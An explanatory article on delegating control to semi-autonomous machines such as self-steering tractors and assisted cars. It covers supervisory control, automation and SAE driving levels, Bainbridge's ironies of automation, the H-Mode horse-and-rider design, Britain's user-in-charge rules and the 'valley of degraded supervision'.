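# Handing Over Control of a Semi-Autonomous Machine: Delegation, Supervision and When Oversight Can Be Reduced

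## What it means to hand over control of a machine

A semi-autonomous machine does part of its task by itself and relies on a person for the rest. Examples include cars that hold their lane on a motorway, tractors that steer themselves along a row, drones that hold position in wind and robots that repeat a taught movement. The operator is the person who can command the machine, from on board or from a distance. An operator is a supervisor when their job is to watch the machine and step in if needed. Many drivers now do this job. In China, cars with combined driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches, made up 70% of new passenger car sales in the first part of 2026, according to a ministry figure reported in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026). Cars with nobody at the wheel are rare by comparison. Private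 robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached a combined 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency count reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (The Korea Herald).

A farmer is sowing wheat in a long, flat field. She presses a button and the tractor begins to steer itself along a satellite-guided line. It cannot detect obstacles. After a minute she turns round to check the seed drill, and further down the field she answers a message on her phone. When did she hand over control?

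The driver let the tractor steer itself when she pressed the button, and she stopped watching it when she turned round. She can still intervene because the wheel and the brake are within reach, but she would give that up if she climbed down and sent the tractor on with no remote stop. These are three separate acts, and they differ in how easily she can undo them. She can take back the steering by putting a hand on the wheel. It takes longer to resume watching, since she must find out where the tractor is and what lies ahead before she can steer it properly. If she is standing at the field gate with no remote stop, she can't undo any of the three. A person can also keep watching after losing the means to intervene, as a passenger does in a driverless taxi without pedals, who can see the road but cannot brake. Much of the danger in semi-autonomous machines comes from operators who have permission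 for only one of these acts but perform two.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call the farmer's new job supervisory control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes it as two loops. A computer between the human and the machinery runs the inner loop, measuring and correcting by itself. The human runs the outer loop through the computer, giving it goals and reading its reports. Often one computer deals with the human and others are at the work site, with a delay or a low-bandwidth link between them.

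Sheridan lists six things that remain for the human to do: plan, teach the machine its task, monitor it, notice when it fails or finishes, intervene, and learn from experience. The farmer plans her passes, enters the width of the drill, watches the tractor, notices when it drifts or nears the hedge, takes the wheel, and sets a better line next season. When she picks up her phone, she stops monitoring, and in practice she also gives up noticing and intervening, which depend on it.

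A supervisor also needs a mental model, a working idea of what the machine will do next. Sheridan separates how definite such a model is from whether it is right. He measures definiteness, which he calls knowledge, in bits:

K = log₂ N − Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here N is the number of possible states of the world and pᵢ is the probability that the person gives to state i. With sixteen possible states, someone who is certain of one of them has 4 bits. Someone who gives one state a probability of a half and two others a quarter each has 2.5 bits. The measure does not depend on whether the person is right, so a driver who is certain that the car will brake for a stopped lorry gets the maximum score even if it will not. Sheridan therefore adds a measure of calibration, which compares the person's probabilities with a reference such as the true ones. The error becomes infinite when the person gives zero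 probability to something that can happen, and Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. Real drivers are not strict Bayesians, but an operator who has completely ruled out a failure will similarly tend to read its early signs as something else.

People often describe the human's position by its relation to "the loop". *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) places a human in the loop when he or she controls the system directly, and on the loop when he or she sets goals and limits, oversees the machine and can still step in. The human is out of the loop when the machine handles routine work alone and he or she returns only for exceptional situations. A designer assigns these positions, but human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for the condition of a supervisor who no longer knows enough about the situation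 to intervene well. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) traces that condition to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and the lower engagement that comes with more automation. This second sense is the one worth keeping, because safety depends on the supervisor's actual condition and not the assigned position. The farmer with her phone is out of the loop in this sense, although the system was designed to keep her on it.

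### Measuring how much the machine does

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. At the time, nobody could build a fully autonomous robot for the job. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it suggests one, and at level 4 it selects one, which the human may or may not adopt. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the human approves. At level 6 it announces its choice in time for the human to stop it. At level 7 it acts and reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if its program determines that the human should be told. At level 10 the computer also determines whether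 to do the job at all.

For a supervisor, the biggest change is from level 5 to level 6. If the human has fallen asleep, a level 5 machine does nothing, but a level 6 machine goes ahead because silence counts as consent. The last few levels mostly change how much the human is told, so a single number on this scale combines who acts with who is informed.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A lane-departure warning gathers and analyses information but leaves the decision and the steering to the driver. The light bar, an older tractor aid, does much the same. Its row of lamps shows how far the tractor has strayed from its line, and the farmer turns the wheel.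 Automatic steering performs all four functions to keep the tractor on its line, but none of them to avoid a person standing there, so the farmer still has to watch for people and act.

Which of the four functions are automated affects how well the supervisor stays informed. The National Academies' committee reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that automating a whole function, from data to action, puts people furthest out of the loop. Intermediate arrangements kept people better informed but generally didn't eliminate the problem.

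Critics cited by the National Academies object that levels of automation lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance and treat humans and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that a level can change from minute to minute, and that "semi-autonomous" has no definite meaning without some such scale. Flemisch and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that levels help engineers, but that users deal with modes and the transitions between them, and that too many modes confuse people. One of their alternatives is based on the way a rider loosens or tightens a horse's reins. The criticism seems right about drivers, because a level describes a design quite well but works poorly as an instruction to the person driving.

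### Driving levels, operating domain and safe fallback

Road vehicles have their own scale, which regulators, carmakers and journalists all use. It comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automated driving wherever a human could drive. SAE's 2026 revision of the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* keeps that range. The levels divide up the driving task, which SAE's 2016 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* sets out as steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination is not part of it. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for handing over control:

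| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | When the machine cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Machine | Human, with limited help from the machine | Human, at once |
| 3 | Machine | Machine | Human, after a request |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Machine |

At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must remain able to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request. In SAE's example, a system for motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene and issues a request, and the driver then has to steer around the wreckage. A Level 3 driver must not sleep. According to *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in the automated driving vocabulary of the European project FAME, that person must be qualified to drive and receptive both to requests and to evident vehicle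 failures. A Level 4 system does not depend on anyone being ready to take over.

In terms of the farmer's three acts, the driver can let the machine act at Level 2 and can also stop watching at Level 3. The human can safely give up the means to intervene only at Level 4. SAE notes that a Level 4 vehicle may even be designed to prevent its user from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash.

In this scheme, a level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car may be at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later. The level describes the role that the design gives the human, whatever the human actually does. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver", according to SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The distinction also matters legally. The Korea Herald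 reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026 and expects them to take effect in January 2027, but that they do not cover assisted systems, which most need an attentive human.

A level of automation means little without its operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and tasks in which the machine was designed to run itself. SAE's examples include heavy traffic on motorways with controlled access, and a city centre with a digital boundary. Driving one fixed route round a company campus in a Level 4 shuttle may be easier to automate than driving an unfamiliar mountain road in a Level 2 car.

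A safe fallback is what the machine does by itself when it leaves its domain, a part breaks, or the human ignores a request. (SAE also uses "fallback" for the human's response.) On the road it usually ends in what standards bodies call a minimal risk condition, which FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The right way to stop depends on the place and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, contrasts two cases. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault might pull on to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt on the spot. The simplest manoeuvres in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) are a straight stop and a stop within the lane, neither of which clears the road for traffic behind. Stopping is easier for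 the tractor, which can do so almost anywhere in its field, and impossible for an aircraft in flight.

### The ironies of automation

A machine without a dependable fallback needs a human ready to take over, but automation tends to make that human less prepared to do so. The classic statement of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including handling abnormal situations. Because automation takes over the easy parts of the job, the operator also loses the practice that the hard parts require.

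People who hand over control of a machine first lose manual skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. The ability to judge how much to adjust a control, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when a fault occurs. Taking over at that point requires more than average skill because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Drivers who learn in cars that steer themselves may similarly lack the skills of earlier drivers.

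A person who hands over control also loses track of the present situation. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually run plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A Level 3 driver may get several seconds. A road is simpler than a chemical works, so the times are not directly comparable, but the driver also needs to catch up before deciding anything.

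Supervising an automatic machine is hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. An alarm can alert the supervisor to a problem, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The supervisor's role is odd because the owner installed the machine because it does the job better than the human, and then asks the human to check its work.

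Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, not her own experiments. Later work, including driving experiments on inattentive supervisors, has mostly supported it. The National Academies' review describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when the system works but makes failures harder to recover from. It also quotes the engineer Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they must take over. Improving the machine does not by itself solve this problem unless the machine no longer needs people to rescue it. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems, which seldom need human intervention, might require the greatest investment in training their operators.

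She limited her argument to machines that need a person to rescue them. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she advised letting the system shut itself down. If a failure unfolds within seconds, she advised relying only on a dependable automatic response, and not building the plant if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The farmer's tractor could shut itself down simply and cheaply if it could detect what lies ahead, but a car at motorway speed often has neither a simple, cheap way to shut down nor a dependable automatic response.

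Anyone who hands over control of a machine has three questions to answer. The first is how much to delegate: which defined parts of the task the machine should do, within what limits, and how the operator will take them back. The second is whether a person can learn to operate such a machine safely when ordinary use gives so little practice at the moments that matter. The third is what evidence would justify watching it less.

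## Choosing what to hand over and how far

Before anyone switches on a semi-autonomous machine, someone must decide which functions it will perform, in which operating domain, and what happens when its actions conflict with the operator's commands. Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and the driver turns the wheel towards a lane that a lorry is about to fill. The car can follow the driver's steering, resist it or ignore it, and its sensors may be wrong about the lorry. Nobody will have time to deliberate then, so the designer must decide beforehand whether the machine may refuse a command, whether it may override what the human is already doing, and whether the human can override it in turn.

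### The horse and the rider

One long-running line of research uses horse riding as a model for how much control to hand over. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) imagined a cyclist crossing a crowded park, late and unsure of the way. The cyclist has to stop to read a map, but a mounted policeman can keep moving while he looks elsewhere because his horse avoids trees and people by itself. The group, most of whom worked at NASA, wanted vehicles that people could use as the policeman uses his horse.

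A rider on a tight rein controls the horse quite directly, as in dressage. On a loose rein the horse picks its path while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle, and the rider can tighten the rein again when necessary. The group left open whether a vehicle should have two distinct modes or a continuous range between them.

The reins carry information in both directions. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues, in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, give the example of a horse that wants to avoid a rut. When it turns its head, the human feels the change in tension and can yield or resist. In a vehicle, a motor in the steering wheel or in a small joystick called a sidestick can serve as the reins. The operator can then feel each correction as the machine makes it, even while looking at something else.

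A horse that is unsure of the way may slow down and try to get its rider's attention, and it may behave differently when the rider is distracted. The NASA design copies both habits. The vehicle switches to a more cautious, stable state when it detects danger or finds no clear path, and adjusts its behaviour to how engaged the operator is. If the operator collapses, it brings itself to a safe state.

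Flemisch and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Horses are imperfect and need watching even on routine rides, and riding takes substantial training. They also thought it premature to expect a machine as capable as a horse. A rider who relaxes the reins benefits from the horse's own reasons not to run into a tree, whereas a car avoids only what its sensors detect and its software treats as an obstacle. Riders also know roughly what frightens a horse, but a new driver has no comparable knowledge of what a car will miss.

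*Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) later added a third position, "secured" rein, to tight and loose rein, and matched the three to assisted, partially automated and highly automated driving. On a secured rein the driver temporarily gives up control and gets it back when, for example, the automation reaches its limits. Moving from loose to secured rein is roughly the step from Level 2 to Level 3, and it's a bigger step than the name suggests because the driver no longer has to hold the reins at all.

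### From metaphor to prototype

NASA and the German Aerospace Center turned the metaphor into a working design called H-Mode. They began without any automation. In the early trials that Goodrich and colleagues describe, a second person sat behind a curtain and, with the participant's knowledge, played the part of the machine, using a sidestick electronically linked to the participant's. In one task, participants had to follow another vehicle at a suitable distance. The two people had different ideas of what was too close, so they had to negotiate by pushing on their sticks. The researchers drew a small vocabulary of signals from these sessions. The stick vibrates to signal danger and pushes away from it. A double tick proposes a change of speed or distance, and the human takes back the tight rein by gripping the stick firmly.

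The aircraft version shows how such a design can settle disagreements between the pilot and the automation. On a tight rein, the automation gives little or no help until it detects a conflict, such as terrain ahead. It then alerts the pilot and, if the conflict becomes severe, pushes the stick towards safety. The pilot can push back. Once the pilot has clearly shown that they understand the conflict and intend to continue, the automation can resist less or stop resisting, so the pilot has the final say.

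On a loose rein, the aircraft flies a defined task, such as a published approach, but the pilot has to confirm each major step. At decision height, where the pilot must commit to landing or climb away, the aircraft lands only if the pilot makes a control input. Otherwise it climbs away, which is the more cautious option if the pilot has fallen asleep. Goodrich and colleagues were still planning their simulator evaluations when they wrote the paper, so it shows that the rules are consistent with each other but not whether pilots do better with them.

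Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, tested the car version in a driving simulator with ten people aged 18 to 59, who steered with a sidestick along 3.5 km of winding two-way road. Some runs added a visual search task on a screen to the side. Everyone drove in four modes: manual, tight rein, loose rein and full automation. On a tight rein, the stick nudged the driver gently. On a loose rein, the automation did most of the driving, but the driver had to add some force in bends and to accelerate. Under full automation, drivers could let go of the stick.

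More automation let people do more besides driving. They finished an average of 6.6 search tasks when driving manually and 35.2 under full automation, and they reported less effort. At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a bend and a warning sounded. The five people under full automation at that moment all left the road, while the five on a loose rein all stayed on it, although some strayed briefly into the opposite lane.

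The researchers called these results preliminary and had not yet analysed them statistically. Still, if drivers had been assigned to modes at random and the mode had made no difference, a split this clean would occur only about once in 126 trials. The loose-rein drivers had a hand on the stick, and because the failure came in a bend, they were probably already adding force in the right direction. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of feeling what the machine does from that of simply having a hand in place. It does suggest that people judge the trade-off poorly, since the drivers had rated full automation highly before it failed.

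Flemisch, Bengler and colleagues (2014) compare H-Mode with a related design, Conduct-by-Wire, in *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles*. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver uses a special interface to delegate whole manoeuvres, such as a lane change, which the car then carries out, whereas an H-Mode driver keeps a continuous feel for the vehicle's movement.

The study by Herzberger and colleagues combined elements of both. Drivers ordered manoeuvres by either swiping the steering wheel or pushing and twisting it. Twenty-six people tried both methods at Level 2 and at Level 3 or 4, and also drove manually. In every condition, more than 75% of the situations ended as they should have. Participants liked pushing and twisting at the higher levels even better than driving manually.

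The problems arose at Level 2, where the driver had to keep at least one hand on the wheel to supervise the steering, and the same wheel had to recognise gestures. The software sometimes mistook the resting hand for part of a swipe. Some drivers pushed too gently to trigger a lane change and slowly steered the car into the next lane themselves, believing they were giving a command. The test used a static simulator with no road feel through the wheel, so the error rates may not carry over to real cars. The confusion could easily carry over, because it came from the design.

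### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

H-Mode is a form of blended control, in which human and machine steer at the same time. Flemisch and colleagues describe an early lane-keeping system that supplied about 80% of the force needed to stay in lane, while the driver supplied the rest. A driver who stopped steering would therefore notice quickly. In traded control, human and machine take turns steering, as with a Level 3 motorway system or the farmer's automatic steering.

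With blending, the operator keeps a hand on the control and can correct a small error without switching anything off, and control never passes over all at once. The drawback is that the operator is never really free to attend to other things. In the simulator, the drivers who could let go had the most attention to spare for the search task, and for many people that spare attention is the reason to buy the machine.

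Blending can also leave it unclear who is in control. If the driver and the automation both try to steer, the driver feels the conflict at once, but if each leaves the steering to the other, the driver may feel nothing until the car leaves its lane. One of the ten drivers in the H-Mode test became noticeably frustrated on the loose rein because the automation had so much authority.

Traded control makes it easier to tell who was driving, and it is the only option when the operator wants to do something else or isn't aboard. Its weakness is the handover between operator and machine. A well-designed machine therefore keeps steering after it asks the operator to take over, until it detects hands on the wheel and a deliberate input.

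Which is better depends mainly on whether the machine can cope alone while a human gets ready. If it can't, the human has to supervise constantly anyway, and a design that keeps the hand busy wastes little and may save the driver when the automation fails. If it can, forcing the human to contribute a fifth of the steering is a nuisance with a doubtful benefit. The gesture study adds a practical warning for designs in between: a control that means "steer" should not also mean "please change lanes". (Some systems also shift the division from moment to moment, which makes it more important that the operator can tell who has control.)

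### Matching responsibility to ability

The group behind the horse model later proposed a rule for checking any such division. It uses four terms. Ability is having the skill and the means to do something, including enough time. Authority is permission to do it. Control is actually doing it, and responsibility covers both the duty beforehand and the blame afterwards. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

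responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Whoever had more of the control should also carry more of the responsibility.

A Level 2 car is travelling at 110 km/h, or about 31 metres per second, towards a stopped lorry. The driver, who has been half watching the road, realises the car is not braking when the lorry is 60 metres away. Braking hard on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly. The driver has full authority to brake and, as the supervisor, full responsibility for the crash, but can no longer stop in time once the failure is obvious.

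The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company that sells it. The argument that the driver could have watched more closely and braked earlier is a fair defense of the usual rule only if a normal person can keep watching in that way for hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of robot safety, similarly concludes that intervention offers limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

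Designers can repair a mismatch by giving the human more time and better information, or by moving responsibility to whoever built or runs the machine. Sometimes they accept one deliberately. In one European prototype, the car could take control in an emergency because the driver would be too slow, but the law required that the driver still be able to override it. The driver therefore had authority without the ability to use it well. This may be tolerable when the machine's decisions may be unreliable, but it should be a deliberate choice.

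### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) is an attempt to move responsibility in this way. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in an authorised vehicle whose self-driving feature is on, who is in a position to take control but is not controlling it. That person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. Legal responsibilities can then shift to an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", according to a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). The government will be able to fine companies and suspend or withdraw authorisations.

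The immunity covers little beyond the driving itself. The user-in-charge still counts as the driver for other purposes, so the rules on tolls and on a driver's condition and qualifications still apply. Parking rules also apply if the user walks away from the vehicle. A user who climbs into the back seat keeps these duties until another person takes over or the feature switches off. A person loses the immunity by tampering with the equipment to use the feature outside its authorised places and circumstances.

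When the vehicle needs the human to take back control, it issues a "transition demand", and the human's immunity continues until a set transition period ends. After that, the human is responsible whether or not they have taken control, unless the offence results from the vehicle breaching certain conditions of its authorisation. The human can also be protected after taking over. If the car's own driving has left it in a bad position and the human takes the wheel but cannot avoid an offence, they are not guilty, provided they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to in the circumstances.

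This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone. How well it works depends on the length of the transition period, which is also a difficulty with UN rules for Level 3 systems. If the period is shorter than a distracted person needs, they become responsible again before they are able to drive. The burden of proof could also cause trouble, because anyone who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that no transition period had run out. Few people could prove this without the vehicle's records.

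The definition fits traded control much better than blended control. On a plain reading, a driver who supplies a fifth of the steering force is controlling the vehicle, and so is not a user-in-charge. A manufacturer that has drivers share the steering for safety might therefore leave them legally responsible.

Drivers could not yet rely on any of this in the summer of 2026. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), described permits for self-driving taxi and bus services, in force since May, as among the first significant parts of the Act to take effect. Much of the rest still needed secondary legislation. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, Parliament still had to approve the principles that define how safely a self-driving vehicle must drive, and techUK expected the remaining consultation around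 the turn of the year. The government aims to put the Act into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

From 7 January 2027, companies may describe a vehicle to the British public as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" only if the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the rule exists because misleading marketing can persuade drivers that they needn't pay attention to the road. A driver who misunderstands a feature's name may hand over far more control than the designer intended.

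### The trouble with scales

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that scales of automation levels, which seem a natural tool for deciding how much to hand over, fail at what designers most need them to do, predict how people will perform. Supporters could cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that found consistent effects, but Jamieson and Skraaning noticed that only four of the 18 used participants who weren't students. They compared those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators.

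A rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was reported for each study. It is 1 if people do better with every step up the scale, −1 if they do worse with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. For routine performance of the main task, the correlations in the five studies were 1, −0.82, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a designer no reliable basis for choosing a level of automation.

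This is weaker evidence against the scales than it first appears. More automation is supposed to harm performance when people have to return to manual work, and only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, measured how well they did then. It found no relation. The comparison shows that researchers had barely tested the idea on professionals, not that it is false.

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, a human-factors researcher who shares many of their doubts about the data. By their account, Kaber defends levels-of-automation scales as convenient and as the best guidance available, wants them divided more finely, and points out that SAE has adopted levels for driving. They reply that finer divisions won't fix a faulty concept, and they give an example from aviation. Several airlines began with policies that defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy,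 but dropped those policies after finding that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, in combinations that have no natural order.

The critics have the stronger argument about prediction. Kaber's SAE example supports the more modest claim that levels can be useful without a theory of how well people will perform their tasks. SAE's levels state who must watch the road and who must respond, and a regulator or a driving instructor can use that information.

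Recent proposals set a level of automation for each step of a decision instead of one level for the whole decision. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) designed controls for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats and split each decision into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. They first built two versions, each with one level throughout. In one, the machine proposed tasks and the human chose. In the other, the human set goals, the machine acted on them, and the human could intervene afterwards. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew more urgent, and neither version was better overall. The researchers then combined the two into a design in which the machine gathers and interprets information largely by itself, the human can reject its ranking of possible actions, and only routine manoeuvres go ahead without approval. Two more experts preferred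 to have different levels for different steps.

Four experts can find an obvious flaw, but they are too few to show that the mixture is safer. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators may lose track of who is in control and rely too much on the machine's reading of the situation. Another problem is that their design lets the machine proceed with "human-approved" actions when a visible countdown runs out, so an operator who is overloaded or looking at another boat approves an action by doing nothing.

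*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* instead uses its six grades, T0 to T5, to rate how strong a claim of trustworthiness the evidence supports. A grade applies only to a particular system, task, environment and division of authority, and it depends on capability, safety, engineering, evidence and oversight together. A robot that is excellent at its task could still get a poor grade if nobody can stop it in time.

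### A delegation table for a tractor

The farmer sowing wheat can do without a number altogether. She needs a list of functions with the limits of each, and a clear answer about who prevails. For her tractor, which cannot detect obstacles, it might look like this:

| Function | What the machine does | Limits | If they disagree | How she takes it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Follows the satellite-guided line | This field, with a good satellite signal | Farmer prevails | Turns the wheel |
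| Speed | Holds the speed she sets | No faster than 10 km/h while steering itself | Farmer can always slow it; the machine refuses to exceed the limit | Presses the brake |
| Implement (the seed drill) | Lowers it at the start of a row and lifts it at the end | Only while moving forward on a planned row | Farmer prevails | Uses a switch in the cab |
| Obstacle response | Nothing | None | Farmer decides alone | She never gives it up |
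| Leaving the field | Stops before the boundary | The boundary she has recorded | The machine refuses to cross it while steering itself | Takes the wheel and drives out |

The tractor may refuse a command in two cases, and both are easy to justify because they limit only what the tractor does on its own. The farmer can still go faster or leave the field by driving it herself. The tractor may not override her, because it has no ability that would make it better than her at judging what to do in an emergency.

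The row on obstacles determines how she can spend her time. She has full responsibility for avoiding people and ditches in the tractor's path, and full authority to do so, but her ability to avoid them depends on looking forward. Automatic steering has made it easier, but no safer, for her to turn round and check whether the drill is blocked. At 10 km/h the tractor covers 2.8 metres a second, so if she looks back for ten seconds, it travels 28 metres with nobody watching its path.

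Inspecting the drill may therefore be the most useful task to delegate next. A sensor that detects a blocked seed tube and sounds an alarm would remove a good reason for looking backwards. It is much simpler than a sensor that recognises a child in tall wheat, and it would improve safety more than a more accurate steering system would.

If she later buys a tractor with obstacle detection, the fourth row changes. The tractor should be able to stop without her permission, since an unnecessary stop wastes only a little time, but it should need her permission to start again, since she can see whether the path is really clear. The entry would be different for a robot that is carrying a heavy load or keeping its balance, because stopping abruptly may do harm. Its owner has to write down a safe fallback for each situation before delegating anything.

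## Estimating whether a person can supervise the machine

The farmer's delegation table leaves her alone responsible for obstacles. How safe that is depends on how often something lies in the tractor's path and how often she fails to stop in time. The same calculation applies to any machine that relies on a supervisor:

mishap rate = dangerous failure rate × probability that the supervisor fails to correct a failure

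A dangerous failure is anything the machine does, or fails to do, that would cause a mishap if nobody intervened. A machine can fail dangerously while working as designed, as when a tractor without obstacle detection drives at a calf. In a made-up example, if the tractor heads for an obstacle once every 200 hours and the farmer fails to stop it in one case in 50, it will hit something about once every 10,000 hours.

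The supervisor's miss rate has to be measured when the machine fails, because those moments may be unusually difficult. A safety driver, the trained supervisor aboard a test vehicle, might miss 1% of failures in clear weather and 10% in fog. If a tenth of the distance is foggy, the average miss rate weighted by distance is 1.9%. But if four out of five failures happen in fog, the driver misses 8.2% of them, and mishaps are more than four times as frequent as one would expect from that average.

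The formula also leaves out mishaps that the supervisor causes, for example by swerving when the machine had the situation under control. Koopman and Osyk therefore write in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that the total failure rate *includes* this product.

### The valley of degraded supervision

Engineers who improve a machine lower its failure rate. Koopman and Osyk argue that they also tend to raise the supervisor's miss rate, because people who rarely see a failure become worse at catching one. Whether the car and its supervisor together become safer depends on which of the two changes faster. The figures below are invented, and describe one test car at three stages of development:

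| The car fails dangerously every | The supervisor misses | A mishap happens every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 1% | 100,000 km |
| 10,000 km | 20% | 50,000 km |
| 1,000,000 km | 50% | 2,000,000 km |

When the distance between failures grows from 1,000 to 10,000 km, the car fails a tenth as often, but its supervisor misses twenty times the share of failures, so mishaps happen twice as often. At a million kilometres per failure, the car fails so rarely that it hardly matters if the supervisor misses half of the failures.

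A declining supervisor can do only limited harm. Even if the supervisor misses every failure, mishaps can't be more frequent than failures, leaving aside mishaps the supervisor causes. Once this car fails less than once in 100,000 km, it is safer with a sleeping supervisor than it was at the beginning with an alert one. The car can be less safe than it was then only somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 km per failure.

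Koopman and Osyk divide development into five regions. Early on, the car starts to run off the road every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test and demand more development, and Koopman and Osyk assume that nobody would take such a car onto a public road. As the car improves, it reaches a region where it fails moderately often but behaves well most of the time. The supervisor stays alert because they expect trouble within seconds or minutes. The main risks are then that the supervisor corrects the car clumsily or eventually gets tired.

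In the next region, which they call the "valley of degraded supervision", the car fails too seldom to keep the supervisor alert but often enough to put people in danger. Beyond the valley, failures are very rare and the car detects most of them itself, early enough to call the human back, which is roughly what designers of Level 3 systems intend. In the last region, the car is believed to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong. It is hard to say how to assess a person whose only task is to respond to something nobody expects to happen.

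To illustrate the idea, they drew two curves, one for machines that are easier to supervise and one for machines that are harder. On the second curve, the supervised test car is for a time more dangerous than an ordinary car with a human driver. Because both curves are hypothetical, a developer can't use them to work out where the valley begins or how deep it is, and a particular machine may not have one.

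If there is a valley, relaxing supervision is a mistake during part of the machine's improvement. Koopman and Osyk think supervisors need more rigorous training and checks as a car moves from immature to moderately mature, and that developers should revisit their safety argument as the failure rate falls. They want developers to show that the supervisor is alert and can manage the failures that occur, and that the machine fails in a way a human can supervise. A car that drifts slowly out of its lane once an hour may be easier to supervise than one that fails to see a pedestrian once a month.

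The farmer may already be in the valley. Her tractor can't detect anything, but it goes wrong so rarely in a nearly empty field that supervising it feels like supervising an almost perfect machine.

### What the laboratory experiments measured

The National Academies' review cites a 1995 experiment in which Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, to help with a navigation task. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The researchers attributed the poorer grasp mainly to a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. They also found that people kept a better grasp when they retained more control.

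Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments on automation and found that more automation improved human performance when it worked but worsened it when it failed, a pattern known as the lumberjack effect. The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions rather than only analysing information.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of these experiments relied on students. They also argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so nobody should expect experiments on simpler tasks to show how people will perform in a power station. If they're right, it is also a mistake to use a laboratory miss rate in the formula for a motorway.

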